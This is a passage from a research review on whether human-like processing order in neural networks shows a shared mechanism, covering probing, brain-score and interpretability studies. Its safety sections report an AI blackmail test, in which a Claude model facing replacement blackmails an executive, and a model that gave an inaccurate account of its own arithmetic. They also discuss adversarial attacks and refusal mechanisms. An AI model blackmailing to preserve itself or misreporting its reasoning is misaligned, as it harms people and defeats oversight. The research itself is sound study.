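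$$\frac{0.49-0.56^2}{1-0.56^2}\approx 0.26$$

That is larger than the reported correlation, even though the model and the people in this example have only the difficulty of the task in common.

The same problem affects reading times and decisions, and better controls for difficulty wouldn't fully solve it. One reader might work out a sentence's grammar in $g$ milliseconds and then its meaning in $m$, while another does the same things in the opposite order. Both take $g+m$, so over a thousand sentences their times would correlate perfectly even though their processing orders are reversed. A correlation between amounts of processing can't distinguish these readers, however large it is and however carefully researchers test it on new data.

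To compare the order of steps, researchers need to know what people have worked out before they finish, which they could test by making people answer too early. If people think of the tempting wrong city first, those with a strict deadline should say Chicago more often than those with plenty of time. Wrong answers under a deadline should also be most common for the states where a model's middle layers favour the wrong city most strongly. Hu and colleagues mention similar vision research, in which changing a network's architecture made it more like people under time pressure.

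A reading study could use two sets of sentences that take people equally long to read overall, one made hard by rare words and the other by distant grammatical connections. If both people and the model process words before grammar, the rare words should lengthen people's first fixations and delay processing in the model's early layers, while the distant connections should cause rereading and affect only the deeper layers. Overall difficulty couldn't explain this difference, because it would be the same for both sets.

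## Can a good fit identify the mechanism?

Even if a model's layers follow the brain's timing and the model predicts people's responses better than any of its rivals, it may not be the one that works most like a person. Models that work differently can predict the same data, so treating a good prediction as proof of a shared mechanism affirms the consequent. How often this inference fails in practice is an empirical question, which researchers can partly answer by replacing the human with a system they fully understand.

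### When researchers know the right answer

In a model recovery test, researchers generate artificial data from one candidate model, fit every candidate to those data as they would to human data, and check whether the model that generated the data fits best. If it often doesn't, then a model's having the best fit to human data is weak evidence about the mechanism.

Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, ran this test on 20 vision models. They started from about 4.5 million human judgments, in each of which someone had looked at photographs of three objects and picked the odd one out. To get an answer from a model, the researchers find the two images that produce the most similar activity and take the remaining one as the odd one out. They first allow the model some adjustment. If $X$ is the model's activity for all the images, with one row per image,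 they fit a matrix $W$ that reweights and mixes the model's features, and compute the similarities as

$$S=(XW)(XW)^{\top}$$

They choose $W$ to make the answers match people's as closely as possible. For a layer with 1,000 units, $W$ contains a million adjustable numbers. After this fitting, several models predicted people's choices almost as well as the variation between people allows, and no model was significantly better than the others.

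Avitan and Golan then used each fitted model in turn as the artificial human. They made its choices as random as people's (a person agrees with the majority of other people 68% of the time) and fitted all 20 models to those choices from scratch.

| Artificial choices used for fitting | What the test had to identify | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| A few thousand | One model out of 20 | Below 20% |
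| 100,000 | One model out of 20 | Below 50% |
| 4.2 million | One model out of 20 | Below 80% |
| 4.2 million | One model out of 30 | About 70% |
| 4.2 million | The type of training (3 types) | 74% |
| 4.2 million | The type of architecture (2 types) | 70% |

A random guess among 20 models would be right 5% of the time, so the method does better than chance. The result for architecture is less impressive, since a random guess between two types would be right about half the time.

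The errors also favoured certain models. One version of CLIP, an OpenAI model trained to match images with captions, often won on data that another model had produced. That makes a win by CLIP less informative than the overall rate suggests. Imagine a favourite that always wins on its own data and also wins in 10% of the tests on data from each of the other 19 models. If all 20 are equally likely beforehand, a win gives the favourite a probability of only

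$$\frac{1}{1+19\times 0.1}\approx 34\%$$

Fitting causes much of the confusion between models because it adjusts every model to match the same human judgments, which makes the models more alike. The models that changed most during fitting were generally the hardest to recover. When Avitan and Golan allowed less adjustment, they recovered the true model more often, but the models predicted human judgments less well. A researcher who picks the method with the best predictions will therefore tend to pick one that is bad at telling models apart.

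These rates apply to one behavioural task and one set of models, and Avitan and Golan don't extend them to brain recordings. They also point out that the test is easier than real research in one important way, because the true model is always among the candidates. When researchers compare 20 networks with people, none of the candidates is the human brain itself.

Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023), in *System Identification of Neural Systems*, ran a similar test for brain scores. They replaced brain recordings with noise-free activity from known vision networks. The candidates were six architectures, including the one that had produced the activity, usually retrained from a different random start. With linear regression, the usual method for brain scores, the right architecture scored highest for most layers, but not for several layers in three of the networks. For some layers of ResNet18, which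 runs only forwards, CORnet-S scored highest, and because CORnet-S has feedback loops, a neuroscientist who got that result from a brain would have reported loops that didn't exist.

Han and colleagues report results for each layer, not an overall recovery rate. They also tried centred kernel alignment, which fits no weights and only compares which images produce similar activity in the two systems. It identified the right architecture every time, though sometimes narrowly. Both regression and kernel alignment were less reliable when the candidates did not include the exact architecture and the task was only to tell whether the target was a convolutional network, which analyses small patches of an image, or a transformer. For ResNet34, a convolutional network, the two groups of candidates did not have significantly different scores in six layers with regression and seven with kernel alignment.

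Han and colleagues found that AlexNet, an early convolutional network, predicted real recordings from monkeys' visual cortex about as well as it predicted another AlexNet. A monkey's brain is not an AlexNet, so a score as high as a true match would get doesn't establish a match. The researchers also offer an optimistic reading, that the methods identify architectures reasonably well under ideal conditions and do better with natural images and more recorded neurons.

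The same kind of test would work for claims about processing order. Researchers could simulate recordings from a brain that runs through 48 steps and from one that has only two overlapping responses, add realistic noise, and see whether the timing analysis can distinguish the two sets of recordings.

### The pattern across brain regions

A stricter test can also separate models with similar scores. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues, 2026) compared 47 vision models with fMRI recordings of ten people who watched over a thousand three-second videos. Meta's V-JEPA 2 models came first in the usual ranking, but for most brain regions several very different models did about equally well, given how much scores varied between people. With regression, the best models predicted a person's brain activity at least as well as another person's brain did, partly because a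 single brain recording is noisy. The average of the other nine brains was a much higher benchmark.

Höfling and colleagues then looked at how each brain region relates to all the others. Activity in one person's primary visual cortex (V1) predicts another person's V1 well, nearby areas less well and distant areas worse still. For a region $r$ and a measure of similarity $M$, the alignment pattern is the list

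$$\alpha_r=[M(r,1),\,M(r,2),\,\ldots,\,M(r,N)]$$

over all $N$ regions of the other brain. A model of V1 should reproduce this list, not only its V1 entry. The imaginary scores below show why that matters.

| Predictor | V1 | V4, an intermediate area | Face area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another person's V1 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Model A | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Model B | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 |

The two models tie in a ranking based on V1. But the correlation with the human pattern is 1 for Model A's pattern and −1 for Model B's. Model B predicts V1 because it contains features that help predict the whole visual system, and it isn't a good model of V1 in particular.

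In the real data, the patterns were very consistent from person to person and differed between regions. No model reproduced them as well as another person's brain did. The V-JEPA models did poorly on this test in most regions, and were eliminated when the researchers required a model to do well on both the score and the pattern. A model met that requirement by coming close to the best available model, so it could pass without coming near the human standard.

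If an early layer of a network predicts V1 and the face area about equally well, its good fit to V1 doesn't support the claim that the network's layers correspond to successive brain regions. The study also can't test the order of processing over time, because it used one fMRI measurement per region for each video and averaged the models' activity over the whole clip.

A good score can also depend on the wrong part of the input. Malhotra and Bowers (2024), in *Predicting brain activation does not license conclusions regarding DNN-brain alignment*, examined recordings from macaque inferotemporal cortex, a late visual area, that many researchers use to rank networks as models of object recognition. The monkeys had seen objects against random backgrounds. When the networks were given the same object from the same angle but against a different background, their predictions explained less than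 half as much of the variation in the monkeys' neural responses. The neurons may well respond to backgrounds, in which case the networks modeled them correctly. But then the score measures something other than object recognition, which could be detected only by changing the pictures.

### Information that a model doesn't use

Changing the input shows which features a prediction depends on, but researchers have to change the model's internal activity to find out which information the model itself uses. A probe can't show this, because a layer may contain information that later layers ignore. Suppose a layer's activity consists of two numbers, $a$ and $b$, and the rest of the network uses only $a$. If $b$ records whether a word begins a phrase, a probe will find phrase boundaries perfectly, but setting $b$ to zero won't change the model's output. This can easily happen in a transformer, because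 information can stay in the residual stream after the last layer that uses it.

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested use by removing information. They trained a linear probe to find a property such as part of speech, then deleted the direction that the probe relied on. For a single direction $w$, this turns the activity $h$ into

$$h'=h-\frac{w\cdot h}{w\cdot w}\,w$$

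A new probe may still find the property in another direction, so they repeated the procedure until no linear probe could do better than always guessing the most common answer. They then measured how well BERT still predicted words. Deleting many directions damages a model regardless of what those directions contain, so they also deleted the same number of random directions as a control.

The table gives the results for the last layer of the 12-layer BERT, whose activity has 768 dimensions. The words were visible to the model, so it only had to reproduce them. Its accuracy before any deletion was 94%.

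| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions deleted | Word accuracy after deleting random directions | Word accuracy after deleting the property |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76% | 738 | 12% | 7% |
| Part of speech, detailed | 90% | 585 | 56% | 12% |
| Part of speech, broad | 92% | 264 | 90% | 62% |
| Named entities | 94% | 133 | 93% | 83% |
| Start of a phrase | 85% | 36 | 94% | 94% |
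| End of a phrase | 83% | 22 | 94% | 94% |

The probes found phrase boundaries with over 80% accuracy, but BERT predicted words just as well after this information was deleted. Across the six properties, probe accuracy was almost unrelated to how much deleting the property hurt word prediction. Six properties are too few to rule out a relationship, but the phrase-boundary result is enough to show that a probe can find information the model doesn't need for predicting words. The result for grammatical relations is weak evidence either way, because the researchers had to delete almost the whole representation (738 of 768 dimensions).

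"Unnecessary" applies here only to predicting words from the last layer. There is some sign that BERT uses phrase boundaries in earlier layers. Elazar and colleagues hid the word, as in most of BERT's training, and deleted information from one layer at a time. Phrase boundaries mattered most in layers 5 to 7, named entities at layer 4, and broad parts of speech around layer 3, with another peak at layer 12.

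That looks a little like the pipeline that Tenney and colleagues described, in which parts of speech come early. With the word visible, the setting in which Tenney and colleagues had probed BERT, the picture was quite different. Both parts of speech and named entities mattered most in layer 11, where deleting them cost about 41 and 31 percentage points of accuracy. Yet probes could identify parts of speech at every layer with over 80% accuracy. So the depth at which information is readable and the depth at which the model relies on it can be far apart, and the second depends on what the model has to do. (Tenney and colleagues used the larger BERT, so part of the disagreement could come from the model.)

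This deletion method removes only what a linear probe can find, and later layers sometimes rebuilt the property from what remained. It can also remove other information correlated with the property. To check for this, Elazar and colleagues gave BERT the correct labels back and retrained its output step. Accuracy recovered for most properties but only partly for grammatical relations, which suggests that deleting those relations had also removed other information.

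### Running a network on brain activity

Sexton and Love (2022), in *Reassessing hierarchical correspondences between brain and deep networks through direct interface*, applied a similar test of use to the match between networks and brains. If a network's layer really corresponds to a brain region, they reasoned, the region's activity should be able to take the layer's place. They split an object-recognition network, VGG-16, at a layer $q$. Normally the first part, $g_q$, turns an image into activity, and the second part, $g'_q$, turns that activity into the name of an object:

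$$\text{answer}=g'_q(g_q(\text{image}))$$

They fitted a linear translation $W$ from brain activity $r$ to the activity of layer $q$, then ran only the second part of the network:

$$\text{answer}=g'_q(Wr)$$

The network now had to name an object from the brain activity of someone looking at it. None of the images in the tests were used to fit the translation.

In two sets of human fMRI recordings, the network gave better answers when activity from any brain region, even V1, the first visual area in the cortex, was fed into a late layer. Monkey recordings, which were available only for V4 and inferotemporal cortex, also worked best with late layers. Yet when Sexton and Love analysed the same monkey recordings in the conventional way, they got the familiar result that the earlier area matched earlier layers and the later area matched later ones. The recordings and the network were the same,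 so the apparent hierarchy depended on whether the researchers measured how similar the brain activity was to a layer's activity or how well the network performed when that brain activity was fed into it.

Sexton and Love explain this with long-range feedback. Most activity in an early area reflects simple properties of the image, and conventional analyses pick this up. But a smaller part reflects information about the object sent back from later areas, and this part can drive the network to a correct answer. The timing in the monkeys fits this account. In raw firing rates, past V4 activity helped to predict inferotemporal activity first, and prediction in the other direction came later. The order was reversed for activity that could drive the network. Because this analysis only tests whether one signal helps to predict another, it supports the feedback account without proving it.

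One objection is that early layers need finer detail than fMRI can supply. Sexton and Love reply that activity too coarse to drive a layer can't justify a claim of correspondence with that layer. They also fed the network compressed versions of the images, which worked best in the earliest layers. This suggests the method isn't biased towards late layers in principle. However, the 1,200 clean measurements in each compressed image carry far more detail than a noisy scan of V1. Adding scanner-like noise to the compressed images would be a fairer control. If the best layer then moved later, noise could explain much of the result.

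V1 could also help name an object in a simpler way, without any feedback from later areas. In ordinary photographs, colours and textures are related to the kind of object, as green backgrounds are to horses. V1 could supply these cues, much as the backgrounds did in the work by Malhotra and Bowers. This is less likely for the monkey pictures, which had random backgrounds, but those recordings didn't include V1.

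Other studies also question a simple hierarchy in vision. *Brain-optimized neural networks learn non-hierarchical models of representation in human visual cortex* (St-Yves, Allen and colleagues, 2022) describes networks that learned to predict brain activity without arranging the visual areas in a sequence. *Brain hierarchy score* (Nonaka, Majima and colleagues, 2021) measured how closely the layers of 29 networks followed the hierarchy of visual areas. Networks that were better at recognising images followed it less closely, so a brain-like order evidently isn't necessary for recognising objects well.

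### A human-like step and a human-like story

Researchers can intervene much more precisely in a language model than in a brain. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, produced particular answers. They built a replacement model whose parts, called features, often respond to recognisable concepts. They then drew a graph of which features influenced which, and tested it as a hypothesis by changing activity in the original model.

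One prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. A person who hasn't memorised the answer would think of Texas and then of Austin. The graph contained the same intermediate step, with features for Dallas activating features for Texas. To test this step, the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated California features they had found with a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento".

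This was a severe test. If the Texas features had not affected the answer, swapping them would have changed nothing, and if the swap had merely disrupted the model, there was no reason for the answer to be California's capital. Other interventions showed which steps depended on which. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected those for saying a capital, and suppressing the features for "capital" left the Texas features largely intact. The depth at which a probe finds each concept could not have shown these dependencies, because an earlier concept need not contribute to a later one.

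The human-like account was still incomplete, because the graph also contained a shortcut from Dallas to Austin alongside the two-step route. People probably have such shortcuts too, at least for facts they use often. There is also reason to expect the intermediate step in any system that knows many such facts, because it reduces the number of links needed. With 1,000 cities and ten facts about each state, such as its capital and its governor, a system that links every city directly to every fact needs 10,000 links. One that goes through the 50 states needs 1,500, with 1,000 from cities to states and 500 from states to facts. So although the model does take the intermediate step, this doesn't suggest any special similarity to people.

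In another case, the human-like account was wrong. The model answered 36 + 59 correctly, and when the researchers asked how it had got 95, it described the method taught in school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. But its internal activity showed two paths running in parallel. One estimated that the sum was near 92, and the other worked out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 must end in 5. Together, these results are enough to find the answer without carrying. If "near 92" means from 88 to 97, for example, 95 is the only number in that range that ends in 5.

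Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to training. The model learned to explain addition by imitating the explanations people write, but it learned to add through a separate process that only rewarded correct predictions. Its method still partly resembles a person's. Its circuits include a memorised table of single-digit sums, and it estimates, as some people do when they add in their heads. But it didn't follow the sequence it described, which was to add the ones, carry, and then add the tens.

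A researcher could have arrived at either human-like account without looking inside the model, the first by thinking about how people would answer and the second by asking the model. The two accounts were equally plausible. Resemblance helped suggest what to look for, and the intervention showed whether it was there. Two cases can't show how often human-like accounts are right, especially since Lindsey and colleagues chose examples where their method had worked. The method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

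Swapping can also show which of a model's behaviors depend on a human-like step. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped "Spanish" for "French", Claude Sonnet 4.5's answers about a passage changed but the language it wrote in did not, so the interpretation "the model identifies the language here" would have been only partly correct.

### Training a model away from the brain

If a resemblance to the brain matters for how a model works, removing it should make the model work less well. Merlin and Toneva (2026), in *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, tested this on small versions of BERT, GPT-2 and Llama. They used fMRI recordings of eight people reading *Harry Potter* and six people reading stories from a radio show. They gave each model an extra output that learned to predict the reader's brain activity, and reversed the training signal passing from this output to the rest of the model, so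 that the rest of the model learned to make the prediction fail. Ordinary training on the same stories maintained the model's ability to predict words.

For comparison, they put other copies through the same procedure with the brain images in scrambled order. They compared a pair of models only if both predicted words about equally well and the first model had significantly lower brain scores. With BERT and *Harry Potter*, models based on six of the eight readers met these conditions.

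On more than 200 language tests, the models trained away from the brain did worse overall than the comparison models. The difference was significant for BERT and Llama. For GPT-2 it narrowly missed significance with *Harry Potter* (p = 0.055), and the results with the radio stories were inconsistent, because the training had removed less of the match with the brain. The losses seemed largest in tests of grammar and meaning, but when Merlin and Toneva averaged over all the models and recordings, no single area of language showed a significant difference. Their main measure counts how often one model significantly beats the other, so it doesn't measure how much ability the models lost.

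Merlin and Toneva conclude that a model needs brain alignment to keep its linguistic competence. A less interesting explanation fits the results about as well. Brain activity during reading reflects how common the words are, what they mean and how the sentence fits together. A model can only become bad at predicting that activity by hiding or discarding such information, which it also needs for language tests. It would then do worse on those tests because it lost useful features, and brain alignment would matter only because the same features help predict brain activity. Antonello and Huth gave a similar explanation for why good language models have high brain scores.

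The scrambled images don't exclude this possibility. They control for the effects of the procedure, but scrambled brain activity has little to do with the text, so the comparison models had little useful information to discard. A better control would train a model to be bad at predicting something else that depends on language. The internal activity of Antonello and Huth's German translation model would be a good choice, because it can't have a special connection with the readers' brains. If that training did just as much harm, the loss would not be evidence that resemblance to a brain matters.

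It is also unclear how much competence the models lost in practice. The 200 tests used probes, and the models still predicted words in the stories about as well as the comparison models. As with the phrase boundaries in BERT, some of the lost information may have been readable by the probes but not needed to predict words. The training may also have left some information in a form the probes couldn't read, since Elazar and colleagues cite evidence that reversing the training signal doesn't remove information completely.

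Merlin and Toneva also trained models to predict brain activity better. These models beat the comparison models in every setting, which is some evidence that brain recordings contain a useful training signal. But the comparison models had been through the reversed training, which may have harmed them. Compared with the original models, which had neither kind of training, the brain-trained models did better in most settings but worse in some. The study measured brain scores only at the last layer, so it can't show whether a model's competence depends on processing language in the brain's order.

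## What would make a human-like order informative about an AI system's safety?

If a model works through a request in the order a person would, people may expect it to handle unfamiliar requests as a sensible person would, because they have a lifetime of practice at predicting other people. This expectation depends on three inferences. The similar order has to indicate a similar mechanism, the mechanism has to make the model respond to new situations as people do, and those responses have to be acceptable.

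The evidence weakens at every step. Suppose, for simplicity, that each step depends only on the one before, and write $M$ for a similar mechanism, $G$ for similar generalisation and $A$ for acceptable behaviour. A match that changes the probability of $M$ by $\Delta P(M)$ then changes the probability of $A$ by

$$\Delta P(A)=\Delta P(M)\,[P(G\mid M)-P(G\mid \text{not }M)]\,[P(A\mid G)-P(A\mid \text{not }G)]$$

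In the earlier illustration, a match raised the probability of a shared computation from 50% to 60%. If both brackets are 0.5, that match raises the probability of acceptable behaviour by only 2.5 percentage points. The more impressive match, which raised the probability of a shared computation to 84%, adds 8.5 points. The last bracket can be negative, because people don't always behave well.

### Brain-like vision and adversarial images

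Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024), in *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, make the best case for learning about safety from the brain. People are the only known agents with general intelligence, and they usually cope with unfamiliar situations, explore without disaster, understand what others mean and cooperate. The paper also cites Nick Bostrom's argument that a detailed simulation of a human brain would be easier to understand than other advanced AI, and might inherit human motives. A shared processing order is a much smaller resemblance to the brain than a detailed simulation, so only part of that argument applies to it.

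The best evidence comes from adversarial images, such as the subtly altered panda that a network classifies as a gibbon. Several teams have trained networks to classify images while also matching recordings from the visual cortex of mice or monkeys, or have built a model of that cortex into the network. Mineault and colleagues list accuracy gains of 9% to 37% on noisy, altered or adversarial images. However, most of these studies compared their networks with undefended ones, not with networks trained on adversarial images, which is the best existing defence.

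Mineault and colleagues therefore ran a simulation in which a robust "teacher" network stood in for the brain. A student network learned either from the teacher's labels alone or also by matching which inputs produced similar activity in three of the teacher's layers. With the smallest dataset, the student classified 45% of attacked inputs correctly when trained on labels alone and 62% when matching was added. Adversarial training reached 68%, and combining it with matching added at most one more point. In a second simulation, which used photographs, noise in the teacher's activity reduced and eventually eliminated the benefit of matching, which is a concern because brain recordings are noisy. Mineault and colleagues see only a "rather narrow" direct path from brain data to robust networks, but hope that understanding the brain will inspire better methods.

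The simulation is good evidence that shared processing can produce shared generalisation, because matching the teacher on ordinary inputs made the second student more robust to attacks. But that student matched much more than the order of the teacher's processing. Two networks can both process edges before objects and still differ in which objects they represent as similar. Testing the value of order alone would require a student that matches only the sequence in which information becomes available in the teacher.

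More recent work also suggests that content matters more than order. *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* (2026) describes networks guided by recordings from seven successive areas of the human visual pathway. Guidance from later areas made the networks more robust than guidance from V1, and random or shuffled brain data gave no benefit. In each case, the researchers matched the brain area to the network's second-to-last layer, so the networks became more robust without having to reproduce the areas in the brain's order.

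Studies of the reverse question, whether robust networks are more brain-like, disagree. *Rethinking Brain Decoding with CLIP* (2026) found that adversarially trained versions of CLIP matched human fMRI recordings better than ordinary ones. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) compared nine robust networks with neurons in macaque visual cortex and found no such improvement, although robust networks trained in similar ways closely resembled one another. The studies used different species and measures, so both results may be right. *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust* (2022) raises the more basic possibility that biological neurons are no more robust than those of a well-defended network.

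*Gaslight, Gatekeep, V1-V3* (2026) examines something closer to chatbot behaviour. It reports that, among 12 models that process both images and text, those that better matched early visual cortex tended to be more resistant to users who tried to manipulate them into agreeing. The sample is small, and the models may differ in many other ways. The finding also favours early visual areas, whereas later areas gave the most protection against adversarial images, so a model can evidently be brain-like in a way that helps with one problem and not with another.

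### Human-like and unsafe

Mineault and colleagues acknowledge that people wage war, favour their own group and fall for manipulation, so they want to copy selected properties of the brain, such as robust perception and the capacity to cooperate. This is sensible, but it means resemblance to people isn't itself a sign of safety, and someone has to show which resemblances help.

Some human-like orders do harm. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026), Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions, and used its internal activity to find a direction for each emotion. Early layers mostly reflected the emotional tone of individual words, and later layers took account of context. For example, a user wrote happily about having taken a painkiller, and the researchers varied only the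 dose. When the dose was dangerous, the "terrified" direction became more active, but only in later layers. Many readers would call this order human-like.

The same directions also affected the model's behavior in a blackmail test, in which it learns that it is about to lose its position and that the executive responsible is having an affair. An early version of the model resorted to blackmail 22% of the time. Strengthening the "desperate" direction raised this to 72%, and strengthening the "calm" direction reduced it to zero, according to the summary in *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026). A desperate person might well resort to blackmail too, so responding as a human would is dangerous in this case.

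Sofroniew and colleagues stress that the mechanisms may be quite unlike those of human emotion, and that their results don't imply that the model feels anything. The finding is still useful for safety, because developers could monitor the "desperate" direction whether or not it resembles anything in a brain. Luo Lab's *How emotions affect LLMs* likewise suggests a kind of psychiatric monitoring for models, while calling it debatable whether their emotional computations can teach us about the brain's. The comparison with people did give the researchers a reason to look for desperation.

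A model could also perceive a situation as people do and want something different. Two people can read the same request, notice at the same moment that it is harmful, and make opposite decisions about whether to help. A match in one setting also doesn't guarantee a match elsewhere. Friedman and Duede illustrate this by distinguishing between believing something and accepting it for practical purposes. A defence lawyer may accept a client's innocence in court without believing it. Unlike beliefs, which stay the same across contexts, acceptances change with what is at stake. Researchers can't determine which of the two a model has by using a probe to detect "this request is harmful" in its activity, so they have to watch what the model does as the stakes change.

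### Appraisal before emotion

According to appraisal theory in psychology, emotions come from people's evaluations of a situation, such as how pleasant it is and who caused it. For example, people who hold themselves responsible when something goes wrong tend to feel guilt, while those who don't may feel sadness. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2025) asked whether language models use appraisals to infer what someone felt. They used 6,800 short event descriptions whose writers had named the emotion they felt and rated the event on 23 appraisals.

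Their main experiments on appraisals used Llama 3.2 1B, a small model with 16 layers. They trained a linear probe for each appraisal and removed from its direction whatever it shared with the other appraisals. They then added the remaining direction, $z_a$, to the model's activity $x$ with strength $\beta$:

$$x' = x+\beta\,\frac{z_a}{\lVert z_a\rVert}$$

At layer 9, adding pleasantness made the model answer "joy" and "pride" more often. Adding other-agency (the sense that someone else caused the event) produced more anger, and subtracting it produced more guilt. This is what the theory predicts. In earlier layers, the same intervention gave results that made no psychological sense, and in later layers it had no effect.

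The experiment establishes that these directions can change the model's answer. It doesn't establish that the model appraises the situation first. Probes for appraisals and probes for emotions both stopped improving at around layer 10, so the layers show no clear order. The intervention could also work without one. If the model scores an emotion by comparing its activity with a direction $w_e$, the intervention changes that score by

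$$\beta\,\frac{w_e\cdot z_a}{\lVert z_a\rVert}=\beta\,\lVert w_e\rVert\cos\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the two directions. Any overlap between the directions for pleasantness and joy will therefore produce more joy, even in a model that recognises joy directly and never uses pleasantness. Tak and colleagues found such overlaps, which were strongest in the early layers. They separated each appraisal from the other appraisals but not from the emotions. They acknowledge that the appraisals may only be correlated with the emotions, or that the influence may run the other way.

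The paper's most informative test could have been the one that combined two appraisals, how pleasant an event is and who caused it. Something pleasant that someone else caused should produce joy rather than pride, which people feel about their own achievements. The main text reports an increase in pride and none in joy, but a figure caption reports an increase in joy, so it is unclear whether the prediction held.

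A stronger experiment would remove the emotion directions from $z_a$ before adding it. It would also delete the appraisal information to see whether the model can still name the emotion, and add an emotion in an early layer to see whether the appraisals change. If appraisals come first, deleting them should make the model worse at naming the emotion, and adding an emotion should not change the appraisals.

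*CAREBench* (2026) tests appraisals without looking inside the model. It changes the appraisals and compares the effect on a model's emotion ratings with the effect on people's. Most models responded broadly as appraisal theory predicts, especially to whether an event fits a person's goals. But some models that predicted negative emotions reasonably well responded much less to the changes, so a model can predict an emotion correctly without relying on appraisals as people do.

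Venkatesh (2026), in *Negative Before Positive*, reports a different order in three small models. Replacing activity from a neutral message with activity from bad news had its peak effect 14% to 27% of the way through the network, compared with 53% to 66% for good news. This resembles how quickly people often notice bad news, but Venkatesh points out that words such as "rejected" are distinctive enough for a model to recognise without much context. The measure could also produce the difference, because bad news lowers the score that Venkatesh used. Venkatesh defines the peak as the "maximum patch effect" but doesn't make clear whether a large decrease counts. If only increases count, the peak for bad news would be the layer where it mattered least. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* found that emotions in models of similar size were easiest to tell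 apart about halfway through.

### Judging harm before planning an answer

Developers would have more reason to care about a claim that a model judges whether a request is harmful before it plans its answer, as people do. If that is true, the model may be less likely to start a harmful task before it detects the harm.

Recent studies support part of the claim. In *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, Weng, He and colleagues (2026) compared 18 models before and after the training that turns them into assistants. Probes could distinguish harmful from harmless requests in the early layers, but the network's preference for refusal words formed mostly in later ones. After training, the last quarter of the layers supplied a median of 64% of the MLP updates' push towards refusing harmful requests, up from 23%.

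But harm was about as easy to read before that training as after it, so a model can have the information early without refusing. *SafeDepth* (2026) shows that an early judgment doesn't determine whether the model refuses, either. A probe at layer 16 separated harmful from harmless requests very well, yet skipping or running a single later layer sometimes reversed the model's decision to refuse.

A model that refuses a request might still have planned a helpful reply while assessing it, then discarded the plan. The study therefore needs to measure planning separately from refusal, for example by testing whether a probe can tell, before the model writes its first word, if a helpful reply would be a list of steps or an explanation. Researchers should also decide in advance where in the text to look. *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately* found information about harm at the end of the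 user's request and about refusal at the formatting tokens that follow it.

A claim that a model processes requests in a certain order "as people do" requires human data. Researchers could interrupt people at random moments after they read a request and ask either whether it is harmful or how they would begin their reply. The order in which the two kinds of answer become better than chance is the human order. If people start planning their reply before they judge harm, or if the order varies widely between people, the comparison with people fails regardless of what the model does.

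Before collecting any data, the researchers should write down what the claim and its rivals predict.

| Account | Order in the layers | Effect of changing the harm judgment | Effect of changing the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm first (the claim) | Harm, then plan | Plan and answer change | Answer changes, judgment doesn't |
| Plan first | Plan, then harm | Answer changes, plan doesn't | Judgment and answer change |
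| In parallel | Any | Answer changes, plan doesn't | Answer changes, judgment doesn't |
| Unused judgment | Any | Neither plan nor answer changes | Answer changes, judgment doesn't |

A finding that harm becomes readable first fits three of the four accounts. The interventions do most of the work of separating them.

### Controls and what they rule out

| Control | Rival explanation it removes | Result that would defeat the claim |
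|---|---|---|
| Requests matched for wording, length and difficulty | The probe detects alarming words, or harm is simply easier to read than the plan | Harm no longer comes first |
| The same network with random weights | Architecture and word identity produce the order | Harm comes first by just as many layers |
| Layers in random order | The strength of the two signals matters, and their sequence doesn't | The gap between harm and plan predicts the model's answers equally well after shuffling |
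| Recovery simulation | The method reports "harm first" whatever the truth | The real model's results look more like those of networks built to plan first |
| Changing the harm judgment | The model has the information but doesn't use it | The plan stays the same |
| New settings | The order is specific to the test requests | The model often plans a harmful step before it registers the harm |

The researchers could match wording by writing pairs like the painkiller messages, where only a number separates a safe request from a dangerous one. They could add harmless requests that sound alarming, such as how to kill a frozen computer program. In half of the material, a single word should reveal the harm while the content of the answer depends on distant parts of the text. The other half should reverse this. If the order flips between the halves, the model is processing nearby words before distant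 ones, as Slobodkin and colleagues suspected of BERT.

Difficulty matters because a stronger signal becomes readable earlier. Suppose two equally common classes are $d$ standard deviations apart in a layer's activity. The best probe's accuracy is then $\Phi(d/2)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, and it reaches 90% when $d$ is about 2.56. If $d$ grows by 0.25 per layer for harm and by 0.125 for the plan, harm reaches 90% at layer 11 and the plan at layer 21. Harm seems to come ten layers earlier, although both signals start together and grow steadily throughout. The gap disappears if researchers instead measure when each signal reaches half its own final strength.

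For the recovery simulation, researchers could train small networks on artificial requests and supply the information about harm only at a chosen layer. They would then know which networks can judge harm first. Suppose the method reports "harm first" for 90% of the networks that work this way and for 30% of those built on each of the three rival accounts. If all four accounts are equally likely beforehand, that report makes the claim only

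$$\frac{0.9}{0.9+3\times 0.3}=50\%$$

likely. If the method were wrong for only 5% of the rival networks, the figure would be 86%. A method that can't recover the right account can't support or refute the claim, much as Avitan and Golan found that the best-fitting vision model was often the wrong one. It is better to find this out before testing the real model.

### Changing the judgment

The most important control is to make the model treat a harmless request as harmful and see whether its plan changes. Results so far conflict. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* reports that adding a harmfulness direction can make models interpret harmless requests as harmful. In the multilingual model studied in *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026), the effect of adding such a direction at layer 10 faded within about two layers and never reached the output. An intervention can therefore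 fail either because the model doesn't use the judgment or because the change didn't last. Researchers should check that the altered judgment is still readable where the plan forms.

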